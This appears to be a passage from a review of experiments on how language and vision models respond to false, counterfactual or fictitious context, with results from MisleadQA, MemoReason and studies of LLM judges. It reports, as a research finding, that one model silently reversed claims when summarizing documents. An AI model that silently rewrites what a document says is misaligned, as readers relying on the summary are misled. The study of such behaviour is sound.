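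He and colleagues interpret the pattern as a balance between low temperatures, which make captions too cautious to add anything useful, and high ones, which make them erratic. The gain should then rise smoothly with temperature before falling, but on PlantVillage and ISIC it first drops below zero at 0.3. Temperature also determines which images enter the comparison, since new captions form new pairs, so part of the variation may come from a changing set of images. Results at temperature 0 are especially hard to interpret because the model writes nearly the same caption every time, which should leave very few contrasting pairs.

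This choice doesn't fully explain the headline gains, though. The table's headline values are GPT-4o's, and the other three vision models also gained between 8 and 17 points on PlantVillage. If the setting was chosen based on GPT-4o's scores, the other models' gains are separate evidence. Choosing the setting on one set of images and reporting results on another would remove the doubt.

The effect also changes sign within one model family. With hallucinated captions, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, rose by 9.4 for the 32-billion version and fell by 4.9 for the 72-billion version. He and colleagues suggest that the largest model already gets enough information from faithful captions. That wouldn't explain why the smallest model also lost accuracy.

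### True, corrupted and irrelevant text in other image experiments

Other experiments on images include the missing baseline, and they usually find that false text hurts performance. In *Words or Vision* (2025), Deng, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image, a question and its correct answer, and asked for two similarly worded descriptions, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. For example, the corrupted text described a pizza with green peppers as having broccoli on it. They used Wikipedia passages as irrelevant text. Every prompt with added text warned the model that the text might be wrong. The table gives accuracy for four of their ten models on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

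| Model | No text | Matching text | Corrupted text | Irrelevant text | Corrupted minus matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 78.8 | −18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.9 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 83.7 | −42.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 79.4 | −63.6 |

Relative to the baseline, the matching text helped GPT-4o by about 11 points and the corrupted text hurt it by fewer than 8, which together make up the 18.5-point difference. The corrupted text did not hurt Claude Sonnet at all, so that model's whole difference comes from the matching text.

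GPT-4o's captions produced gains of up to 14.7 points in He and colleagues' experiment, but the difference is negative in Deng and colleagues' experiment, probably because of how the texts were written. GPT-4o knew the answer when it wrote the descriptions for Deng and colleagues, so the matching text gives the answer away. They confirmed this by removing the image, after which GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly with matching text and 18% with corrupted text. In He and colleagues' experiment, the caption writer had neither the question nor the answer, so a faithful caption might leave out details needed to answer the question. If the guess explanation is right, accuracy was higher in both experiments with whichever text pointed to the correct answer more often.

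Deng and colleagues also measured how often each model followed the text when the image alone and the text alone led to different answers. GPT-4o followed matching text in 69% of these conflicts and corrupted text in 27%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed both kinds about 86% of the time. GPT-4o seems to distinguish true text from false, but its two percentages describe different items. Matching text conflicts with a model's image-only answer mainly when that answer is wrong, and the model may be less certain of those answers.

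The effect of irrelevant text varies between tasks as well as between models. It hardly changed accuracy on everyday photographs, but on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to 53.1%. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B had to name the brand on a web page, unrelated Wikipedia sentences reduced its accuracy from 78.6% to 16.3%.

Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, distinguished text that is merely false from false text that supports a particular answer. One of their images shows boys building a sandcastle, and the answer options are building castles, tunneling, fighting and eating. A "contradictory" text describes the boys flying a kite, which matches no option. An "option-redirecting" text describes them wrestling and shoving, which points to "fighting". Across six models and four benchmarks, redirecting text reduced accuracy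 by far the most, by up to 53.1%, while contradictory text typically changed it much less. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, InternVL3.5-4B chose the wrong option suggested by the text on 63.8% of items. Qwen2.5-VL did so more often in its 7-billion-parameter version (59.0%) than in its 3-billion-parameter version (45.3%).

Le and colleagues matched the redirecting texts to the faithful ones in length, and two people checked every text. However, the faithful texts came from the datasets' human annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false ones, and the contradictory texts tended to be shorter. The results still suggest that a false text does most harm when it supports a specific wrong answer. Le and colleagues didn't test false text that supports the correct answer, the kind that seems to have helped in the robot-gripper and naphthalene cases.

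A caption's effect also depends on how confidently it is worded. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, added captions that strongly suggested a wrong answer to questions about counting and spatial relations. Accuracy fell, but recovered somewhat when the caption ended with a disclaimer that it might be wrong. Correct captions raised accuracy, and the disclaimer reduced that gain. Traits such as confident wording could therefore affect He and colleagues' results if detectors flag confident claims more often than hesitant ones. Misleading captions had less effect on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro than on the open models. The vision models in He and colleagues' main table are older than these four, and newer models may respond less to a caption's guess, whether right or wrong.

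A model that agrees with a false caption may have favored that answer regardless of the caption. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) distinguishes this preference from use of the text with pairs of items that swap what the image shows and what the text claims. The model is using the text if its answer matches the text both times, and has a fixed preference if it gives the same answer both times. Fixed preferences accounted for 28% to 41% of pairs across four models, and a test in only one direction would have counted them as following the text. A skew in the correct answers could matter for skin lesions, as it did for the molecules. If most lesions in the test set are benign, any caption that pushes the model towards "benign" will raise accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for benign and malignant lesions would reveal this.

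He and colleagues' contrast between image tasks and text tasks is confounded because the tasks also differ in subject and difficulty. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a question and a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, and changed only whether the prompt identified the subject by name or by picture. They kept only items where the model recognized the subject and could recall the true fact. Asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the correct artist in 4% of cases when given the title and 52% when given the picture. Gemma-3-27B showed a small difference in the other direction, with 13% for the title and 7% for the picture. For most of the models, an image made the false statement less influential, at least on facts they could already recall.

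## Passages that differ in one fact

In question answering, an experimenter can make a *minimal edit*, replacing only the answer in a passage and keeping the rest. This allows a more controlled comparison than He and colleagues' separately written captions. For example, if one copy gives the year of an election as 1994 and the other as 1998, the copies still have the same length, style, topic and source. If the model's answers differ between the copies by more than they vary across reruns of the same copy, the replaced words caused the difference.

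Even changing a single fact can affect more than a passage's accuracy. The new answer may fit badly with the surrounding sentences, or it may be a less familiar name than the old one, which is a reason to use fictitious entities.

### Substituting one answer for another

Longpre and colleagues, who made the Germany–Taiwan edit, automated the method in 2021 and called it *entity substitution*. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Human graders judged 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

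One of their controls replaces an answer in the passage with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". The model had answered all these questions correctly from the original passage, yet after this edit it gave neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such replies, 40% were variants of the original answer that the strict scoring rejected, and the rest were real changes. Editing itself may therefore cause some of the changes in answers that follow a false edit.

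*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, with several false copies of each passage. The false numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and the false names from slightly wrong to comical. For example, without the passage, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used for agitation, was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

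Across the dataset, the models adopted an error less often when it was large or when they had given their unaided answer a high probability. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, it gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When their own answer was wrong and the passage was right, both models gave the passage's answer about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus wasn't just ignoring passages.

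### One question and three passages

Search systems also return passages that are true but answer a slightly different question, such as last year's figure or the population of another town with the same name. Wang and colleagues built MisleadQA to compare such passages with false ones. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three passages. G (for gold) is true and supports the correct answer. F is a copy of G with the correct answer replaced by a false one. S is a true passage about another date, place or entity, and it supports the same wrong answer to the question as F.

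One question is what Nebraska's minimum wage was on January 1, 1997. The options are $4.25, $5.15, $5.85, $13.50 and "Insufficient information". The table shows the three passages, slightly shortened.

| Passage | Text | True? | About the date in the question? | Answer supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | On January 1, 1997, Nebraska's minimum wage was $4.25. | yes | yes | $4.25 (correct) |
| F | On January 1, 1997, Nebraska's minimum wage was $5.15. | no | yes | $5.15 (lure) |
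| S | On January 1, 1998, Nebraska's minimum wage was $5.15. | yes | no | $5.15 (lure) |

The 400 minimum-wage items come from a Federal Reserve database. Another 367 items come from SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date or place, and 192 come from AmbigDocs, a collection of Wikipedia passages about different things with the same name. Scripts confirmed that F differs from G only in the answer. S is less closely matched, since a passage about another township may differ in several details, but Wang and colleagues made sure that S shared no more words with the question than G or F did. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 150 items and approved all but one.

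Each model answers every question under eight conditions: with no passage; with G, S or F alone; with G and S in both orders; and with G and F in both orders. The six models have open weights and 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three are from the Qwen3 family, and the others are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. No model reasons in writing before answering. The experimenters take the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so random sampling has no effect.

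The next table shows average results on questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. The rows that include G leave out the questions (under 1%) that a model got wrong with G alone.

| Passages, in order | Correct | Lure | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| F | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| G, S | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
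| S, G | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| G, F | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| F, G | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

A true passage about the wrong date, place or entity (S) changed 29.3% of correct answers to the lure, and a false passage (F) changed 75.4%. Adding G lowered the lure rate, averaged over both orders, to 0.9% for S but only to 21.0% for F.

The 29.3% depends heavily on OLMo-2-13B, which chose the lure at nearly the same rate with S (72.8% of its items) as with F (76.7%). The other five models averaged 20.6% with S.

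Failing to notice the mismatch explains only part of the effect. In a separate test on 200 items, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether S concerned the same date, place and entity as the question. The models recognized the mismatch 62.4% of the time, but when answering from S alone, they had still chosen the lure on 20.3% of the items where they recognized it.

### Truth and scope

F and S differ in scope as well as truth, since the false passage, F, is about the right date and the true passage, S, is about the wrong one. The 46-point gap between them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that separating the two factors would require a passage that is both false and out of scope.

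In the Nebraska item, such a passage could give the minimum wage on January 1, 2008 as $5.15, when it was really $5.85. Call this passage X, and let each letter stand for the lure rate with that passage alone. Then

F − S = (F − X) + (X − S)

F and X are both false, so F − X measures the effect of scope. X and S are both about the wrong date, so X − S measures the effect of falsehood. For a fair comparison, the dates in X and S should be equally far from the date in the question, since a figure from 1998 may affect a model's answer about 1997 more than a figure from 2008 would. A fifth passage couldn't complete the set, because a true passage about the right date can't support the lure.

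X would probably mislead the models no more often than S. A model that knew the 2008 wage might distrust X, and one that didn't couldn't tell that X was false. In either case X − S would be zero or negative, so scope would account for at least the full 46 points. The existing results support this. Unlike S, F contradicts a correct answer the model gave on its own, yet the models followed F much more often because F appears to answer the question.

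### Filtering by what the model already knew

For each model, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly without a passage, which left between 388 and 512 of the 959. Without a passage, the models chose the lure on 22.6% of all the questions, so a model may choose it for reasons unrelated to the passage. A model that doesn't know the answer also has good reason to accept the one it reads. The filter is meant to leave only cases in which the passage overrode something the model knew.

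But one correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B got 66 of the 200 minimum-wage questions that vary the state right, or 33%. Suppose that it knew a share k of the answers and guessed evenly among the four substantive options on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.33

so k is about 0.11. It would have known 21 or so of the answers and guessed the other 45, but all 66 passed the filter.

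The lure rates fit this suspicion. Given F, the six models gave the lure 99.6% of the time on those minimum-wage questions, but only 37.3% of the time on the SituatedQA questions that vary the place, which they answered correctly 72% to 85% of the time without a passage. The overall rate of 75.4% therefore includes many items on which the models may have had little knowledge to override.

Changing the order of the options can expose the lucky guesses. Rerunning the test in the same order wouldn't, because a model that always picks its most probable letter will repeat them. On 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues rotated the first four options twice and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all three orders. This left 62% of the items that had passed the original filter. The lure rate fell from 71.1% to 55.3% with F and from 27.7% to 18.4% with S. The discarded items must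 therefore have had lure rates of roughly 97% with F and 43% with S.

The stricter filter removes guesses, but it also changes the mix of questions, probably in favor of well-known facts, so guessing may not account for the whole drop. Averaged over the three orders, F still produced the lure about 40 points more often than S, so the main comparison still holds.

Another approach is to keep all the questions and report the known and unknown ones separately. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) does this with 3,629 questions about news events. Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the false passages in full, to match the true ones in length, so they aren't minimal edits. When told to give the answer it believed correct, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer on 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events. The two sets cover different events and may differ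 in difficulty, but such a large gap suggests that prior knowledge matters a great deal.

### Which passage comes first

G and F make contradictory claims about the same date, and nothing in either passage shows which is right. If the filter worked as intended, the models could have used their own knowledge to decide, but their answers depended heavily on the order of the passages. They chose the lure in 3.9% of cases when G came first and 38.1% when F came first. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 0.4% and 51.5%. An experimenter who tested only with G first would have concluded that a true passage almost completely protects against a false one.

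Order made little difference with S (0.5% and 1.4%), perhaps because G and S don't contradict each other. A wage of $4.25 in 1997 is consistent with a wage of $5.15 in 1998.

The cause of the order effect is less clear. In MisleadQA's prompts, the passages follow the question and its options, so the first passage is also the closest to the question. Wang and colleagues point out that its influence could come from being first or from being closest to the question. Placing the question after the passages would help distinguish between these explanations.

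*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) reports an effect in the same direction for six open-weight models answering 920 yes/no health questions. Each question came with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with the incorrect page first, and reversing the order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The pages differ in much more than one fact, but both runs include both pages, so their content can't explain the change. Accuracy with no pages was 82.4%, so on average the models gained almost nothing from a correct page when an incorrect one followed it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also reports that earlier text has a disproportionate influence when retrieved evidence conflicts.

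### Whether following a false passage is an error

MisleadQA counts the lure as a wrong answer, while the counterfactual part of FaithEval counts it as the right one. For FaithEval, Ming and colleagues therefore tell the model to use only the information in the context, whereas MisleadQA's standard prompt gives no instruction about how to use the passages.

FaithEval's headline comparison is easy to misread because its two scores use different answer keys. GPT-4o's 96.3% without a passage counts true answers, while its 47.5% with a counterfactual passage counts the false answers that the passages support. A model that ignored the passages and kept answering truthfully would fall from 96.3% to almost zero. Under MisleadQA's scoring, 47.5% would be GPT-4o's lure rate, and a lower figure would be better.

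The case for following the text is strongest when the task is to report what it contains. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model summarizing a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If the model silently changes this to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the summary is true but misrepresents the essay, and a teacher who reads it won't see the student's mistake.

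*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes with 940 pairs of documents written from shared templates. Both documents in a pair present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but the claim agrees with what models generally treat as true in one document and conflicts with it in the other. A summary succeeds if it reports the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 66.7% of the conflicting documents, 32.3 percentage points lower than on the agreeing ones. Some of its failures were refusals, which readers can see. The version of Tulu-3 70B trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, more often reversed the claim without indicating the change. This happened in 46.9% of its summaries of conflicting documents on health, science and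 social bias.

When a user asks about the world, the case for following false text is much weaker. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should then give the correct answer whether its context is right or wrong. They score a model by averaging its accuracy with correct and incorrect contexts. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50% if it always follows the context and 60% if it always ignores it. If it follows every correct context and uses its own knowledge when the context is wrong, it scores (100 + 60)/2 = 80%, its highest possible score. Testing with both kinds of context matters because, as Wu and colleagues note, a model could excel on a benchmark of only false passages by ignoring them.

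The disagreement is about which behavior is desirable, which usually depends on the task. For example, a summarizer should preserve a false claim that a medical assistant should reject. The lure rate measures context use in the same way under either scoring rule.

### Correct, misled and abstaining

Wang and colleagues base their advice to report abstentions together with the lure rate on a repeat of the experiment with a stricter instruction. They told the models to use only passages that apply to the exact question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable passages were missing or contradicted each other. The table gives the rates with and without this instruction.

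| Passages | What the instruction calls for | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | correct answer | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| S | abstention | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| F | lure | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| F and G, both orders | abstention | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

With S, the lure rate halved, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, on questions the models had answered correctly without help. Most of the lost correct answers became abstentions, so the lower lure rate is not clear evidence of better judgment. Whether the abstentions are a success again depends on the purpose. They are what the instruction called for, but a user who wanted to know the 1997 minimum wage would have been better off without the instruction.

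The instruction also reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% with G alone, when the only passage was true and answered the question. Abstentions rose by less than one point, so excessive caution doesn't explain the drop. Most of the lost correct answers became wrong ones, including options that no passage mentioned. The two smaller Qwen3 models did worst, with accuracies of 77.9% and 81.3%, while the other four models stayed above 93%. Ming and colleagues found a smaller drop when they told models to answer "conflict" if the context was inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary, consistent contexts fell from 90% to 85%.

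An instruction meant as a safeguard can make a model adopt false answers more often. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that tells the model to check whether a passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and then either answer from it or abstain. On events before GPT-5.1's training cutoff, the prompt raised the model's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%. It also lowered accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

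The rule to answer from the passage is probably the cause, rather than the check. Lai and Huang tested five models on 902 questions about recent events, and all five adopted more false answers when told to give the passage priority without being asked for a check. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%, and it was still 95.6% with the prompt that included the check. These prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of either instruction.

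A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers about the older events with false ones. The third prompt restored 546 of those correct answers, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of its original level. The prompt helped much less when the model had little knowledge of the events. On the 902 questions about recent events, o4-mini still gave the false answer 75.2% of the time.

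## Telling false content apart from unfamiliar content

Replacing a fact in a passage usually makes the passage unfamiliar as well as false. For example, a model's training data probably contains almost no text that calls London the capital of Poland. If accuracy drops after such an edit, the new statement may have conflicted with the model's memory, the model may handle unfamiliar combinations less well, or the edit may have made the text less coherent.

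Adding a fictitious version helps to separate these explanations, because the total change in average score then splits into two parts:

counterfactual − factual = (counterfactual − fictitious) + (fictitious − factual)

The last bracket measures how much unfamiliarity hurts performance, if the fictitious text is as coherent as the original. The other bracket is a rougher measure of conflict with memory, because a counterfactual text keeps real names, which may make it easier to use than a text full of invented ones.

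### A template and its rules

In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar content hurts model performance. They turned 100 Wikipedia excerpts, on subjects such as Toyota and the Apollo program, into templates by marking the details to replace, and each template has 12 questions. They filled in every template ten times with invented details, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 factual ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs.

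Replacing each detail at random would produce nonsense, so every template comes with rules. The instructions for drafting these rules include a short practice text about two children who join a science club. The table shows four details from that text, with one set of replacements that would satisfy the rules.

| Original detail | Rule | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nora joins in 2022 and her brother Sam a year later, in 2023 | second year − first year = 1 | Velda joins in 2014 and Torvin in 2015 |
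| The club wins 3 robotics rounds and 2 quiz rounds, 5 in total | the two counts add up to the total | 4 and 5, 9 in total |
| Sam, a child, is 8 when he joins | age between 4 and 12 | Torvin is 10 |
| A dispute starts in the 18th century and ends in 1802 | the century ends before the year | 17th century and 1724 |

A solver chooses numbers that satisfy all the rules. The software automatically keeps dates in their original order. Without the rule about totals, a text might list 4 robotics wins, 5 quiz wins and 3 wins overall, and a wrong answer could then be due to the contradiction.

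The rules also keep the reasoning the same. To find Sam's age when Nora joined, the model subtracts the gap between the years they joined from his age when he joined, which gives 8 − 1 = 7 in the original and 10 − 1 = 9 in the new version. Nora was 6 at the time, so Sam is about one year older, although the practice text says two. One of its rules copies this error into every version, so it alone wouldn't make the fictitious versions harder.

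### Drops by type of question and answer

MemoReason has four types of question. *Extractive* questions ask for something the document states outright, while the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other *inference*. Each type comes in three forms: the answer changes with the replaced details, stays the same, or is missing from the document, in which case the model should say it can't tell. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from factual to fictitious documents. Each figure is a simple average of the published results for nine models.

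| Question type | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | −5.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Arithmetic | −4.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Temporal | −6.0 | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Inference | −10.8 | −2.0 | +1.1 |

All nine models did significantly worse on the three reasoning types combined when the answer changed, losing 6.5 to 8.1 points. The drop of "up to 15.7%" in the paper's abstract comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions. Over all questions, the models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small loss that still raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%. Longer reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest.

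On the fictitious documents, reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points when the answer changed but only 2.1 when it stayed the same, and the smaller drop was significant for just three models. General reading difficulty therefore seems to explain only part of the loss, since it should lower accuracy whether or not the answer changes. The comparison is imperfect because the two averages come from different questions. When the answer changes, the model also has to produce an unfamiliar name or number, which may itself be difficult. Accuracy on extractive questions fell by 5.5 points, slightly more than on arithmetic, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

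The gap could also arise because memory helps with the factual documents. A model that misreads a passage about Apollo may still recall the right answer, but it has nothing to recall about an invented space program. Suppose a model works out 90% of the answers from either document and can recall half of the remaining factual answers. It will score 95% on the factual version and 90% on the fictitious one, even though unfamiliar names don't impair its reading. Asking the factual questions without the document would show how many answers each model can recall.

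### Errors that match the remembered answer

A model that answers from memory instead of the document should often give the original answer to a fictitious question. Tighidet and colleagues found that models rarely did this. Their "Shortcut Rate", the share of wrong answers that match the original answer, ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. Because invented names might not trigger the memory, they repeated the test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only numbers and dates. The rates were still low, at 2.0% to 3.2%.

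These rates may understate how often accurate models' errors match the remembered answer. In the test with real names, the rate is an average over questions, and a question the model always answers correctly counts as zero. The main results appear to use the same average, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.0% rate would otherwise amount to less than one of its 41 extractive errors. Claude's rate on the 300 reasoning questions was 2.0%, which is equivalent to six questions on which every error matched the remembered answer. With ten versions of each question, those six could account for 6 to 60 of its 325 errors, or 2% to about 19%. The same calculation gives at most 5% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which made 1,634 errors. Even at these upper limits, most errors did not match the remembered answer.

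Partly altered documents mix real names with false claims about them, so they can be used to test whether conflict with memory adds to the loss. In seven models, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50%. Six of the seven did worst with 50% to 80% replaced, then recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when everything was fictitious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% replaced and 92.3% with 100%. This suggests that conflict does a little extra harm, but Tighidet and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the recoveries to be statistically significant. Most of the loss remains even when everything is fictitious and nothing in the document conflicts with memory.

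It is less clear what kind of familiarity matters. On questions whose answers stay the same, replacing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only numbers and dates had no clear effect. Qwen3.5-35B showed the opposite pattern, losing 4.5 points when only numbers and dates changed. If exposure to the names during training caused the drop, it should be larger for documents whose names are more common. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation between the names' frequency in its training data and the size of the drop was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. However, all the subjects are famous, so the range of name frequencies may be too narrow to reveal a relationship.

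### Unmatched questions and newly written documents

In an earlier benchmark, *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a gap that is much harder to interpret. They had a language model rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with altered facts and write 900 new questions about them, but they took their 900 factual questions from three existing datasets with other passages. The comparison therefore doesn't control for question difficulty, which is why Tighidet and colleagues object to it. Because the new questions have no original versions, it is also impossible to check whether a wrong answer repeats the original one.

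Matched questions don't always show models doing worse on unfamiliar content, though. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) built two parallel collections of documents from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. One uses real names, and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones. For example, Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each of the 1,200 questions requires facts from two to four documents.

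Without documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. When they received all the documents they needed, along with some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real entities can interfere with reading. Results were still better with real names when a system had to search for the documents first, partly because the search found fewer of the relevant documents when the names were invented. Real names also helped when a model had to follow links between pages.

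The two studies may have found different results because they made different things familiar. MemoReason's factual documents are real Wikipedia excerpts, which the models may have seen word for word in training. SynthWorlds generated its documents with invented names and then replaced them with real ones, so the wording was new in both versions. If memorized wording makes a passage easier to use, MemoReason would show a drop and SynthWorlds wouldn't. Paraphrasing MemoReason's factual excerpts without changing any facts would test this.

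### Restating three kinds of record

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) compares factual, counterfactual and fictitious inputs on a simpler task. Each input is a record of one to nine facts in the form "subject | relation | object", such as "Slovakia | number of ministries | 15". The model has to express the record in a sentence or two without adding or omitting anything.

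The facts concern local Czech and Slovak matters. The experimenters made the counterfactual version by replacing people, places, dates and so on with random real ones of the same type, and the fictitious version by replacing them with invented ones. They had 912 records in all three versions. Nine open-weight models restated each one in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language with about 25,000 speakers. This produced too many outputs to grade by hand, so an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs, rated each output from 1 to 5 for agreement with its record.

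Their main judge, Kimi K3, gave average scores of 4.49 for factual records, 4.46 for fictitious ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Calculated before rounding, the counterfactual penalty splits as follows:

−0.049 = −0.019 (counterfactual − fictitious) − 0.030 (fictitious − factual)

The whole penalty is equivalent to one output in twenty losing a single point. This is very small, though statistically distinguishable from zero, and more than half of it appears even when the record doesn't conflict with the model's memory. Models occasionally overrode a record. For example, when a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. Telling the models to treat every record as authoritative hardly changed the average score.

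A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the same outputs and put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, more than three times as high.

### When a judge favors one condition

An LLM judge can agree well with people overall and still distort a comparison. Suppose that its score equals a human's score plus a bias, b, that depends on the condition. Then

judge's penalty = human's penalty + (b for counterfactual − b for factual)

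A judge could match human scores exactly, except for taking a point off one counterfactual output in six. If the three conditions are equally common, it would disagree with people on one output in eighteen, an agreement rate of 94%. But if human scores showed no counterfactual penalty, the judge's scores would still show an average penalty of 0.17 points.

To check the judges, Kochelka and colleagues graded 540 outputs themselves without seeing the judge's scores, used their grades to refine DeepSeek's instructions, and then graded another 108. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 on the first sample to 0.350 on the second, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. On the first sample, 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human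 score, which would have looked acceptable without the second sample or another judge for comparison.

They also told each judge whether a record was factual, counterfactual or fictitious, which should not affect whether a sentence matches the record. DeepSeek's scores for counterfactual records rose by 0.25, while those for factual records barely changed, and its agreement with people declined. Kimi's scores changed no more than expected from a rerun.

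The most direct check compares the judge's scores with human scores separately for each condition. On the 648 hand-graded outputs, Kimi scored higher than the human graders by 0.35 points for factual records, 0.25 for fictitious ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This is a bias of 0.19 points against counterfactual records relative to factual ones, almost four times the 0.049-point penalty in Kimi's scores. Correcting for it would turn that penalty into an advantage of about 0.14 points. The correction is unreliable, because the hand-graded sample deliberately included many flawed outputs and the bias may be smaller on typical ones, but it means that even the direction of the true effect is uncertain.

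The bias can be far larger when a judge compares answers with a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges mark candidate answers to questions against a correct reference, then against a false one. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges did especially badly when the candidate answer matched the false reference, often marking the answer incorrect. In a paired experiment, this error would lower the scores of models that correctly followed a counterfactual passage.

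MemoReason is less exposed to this problem. Its scoring accepts exact matches and sends only the remaining answers to an LLM judge, which agreed with a human reviewer on all 200 examples checked. Its invented names also leave little for the judge's prior knowledge to contradict. Lee and colleagues found the bias much weaker when the false reference was an obscure person than when it was a famous one.

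### Why the two results differ

Familiarity appears to matter when a model answers questions about a document, but hardly at all when it restates a record. The task could explain this difference. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models on the same facts in several tasks. When a model only had to copy the relevant sentence from a passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. When it had to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed. Restating a record is closer to copying. However, the study scored copied sentences against a list of acceptable extracts and used multiple-choice questions for the other tasks, so the format changed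 along with the task.

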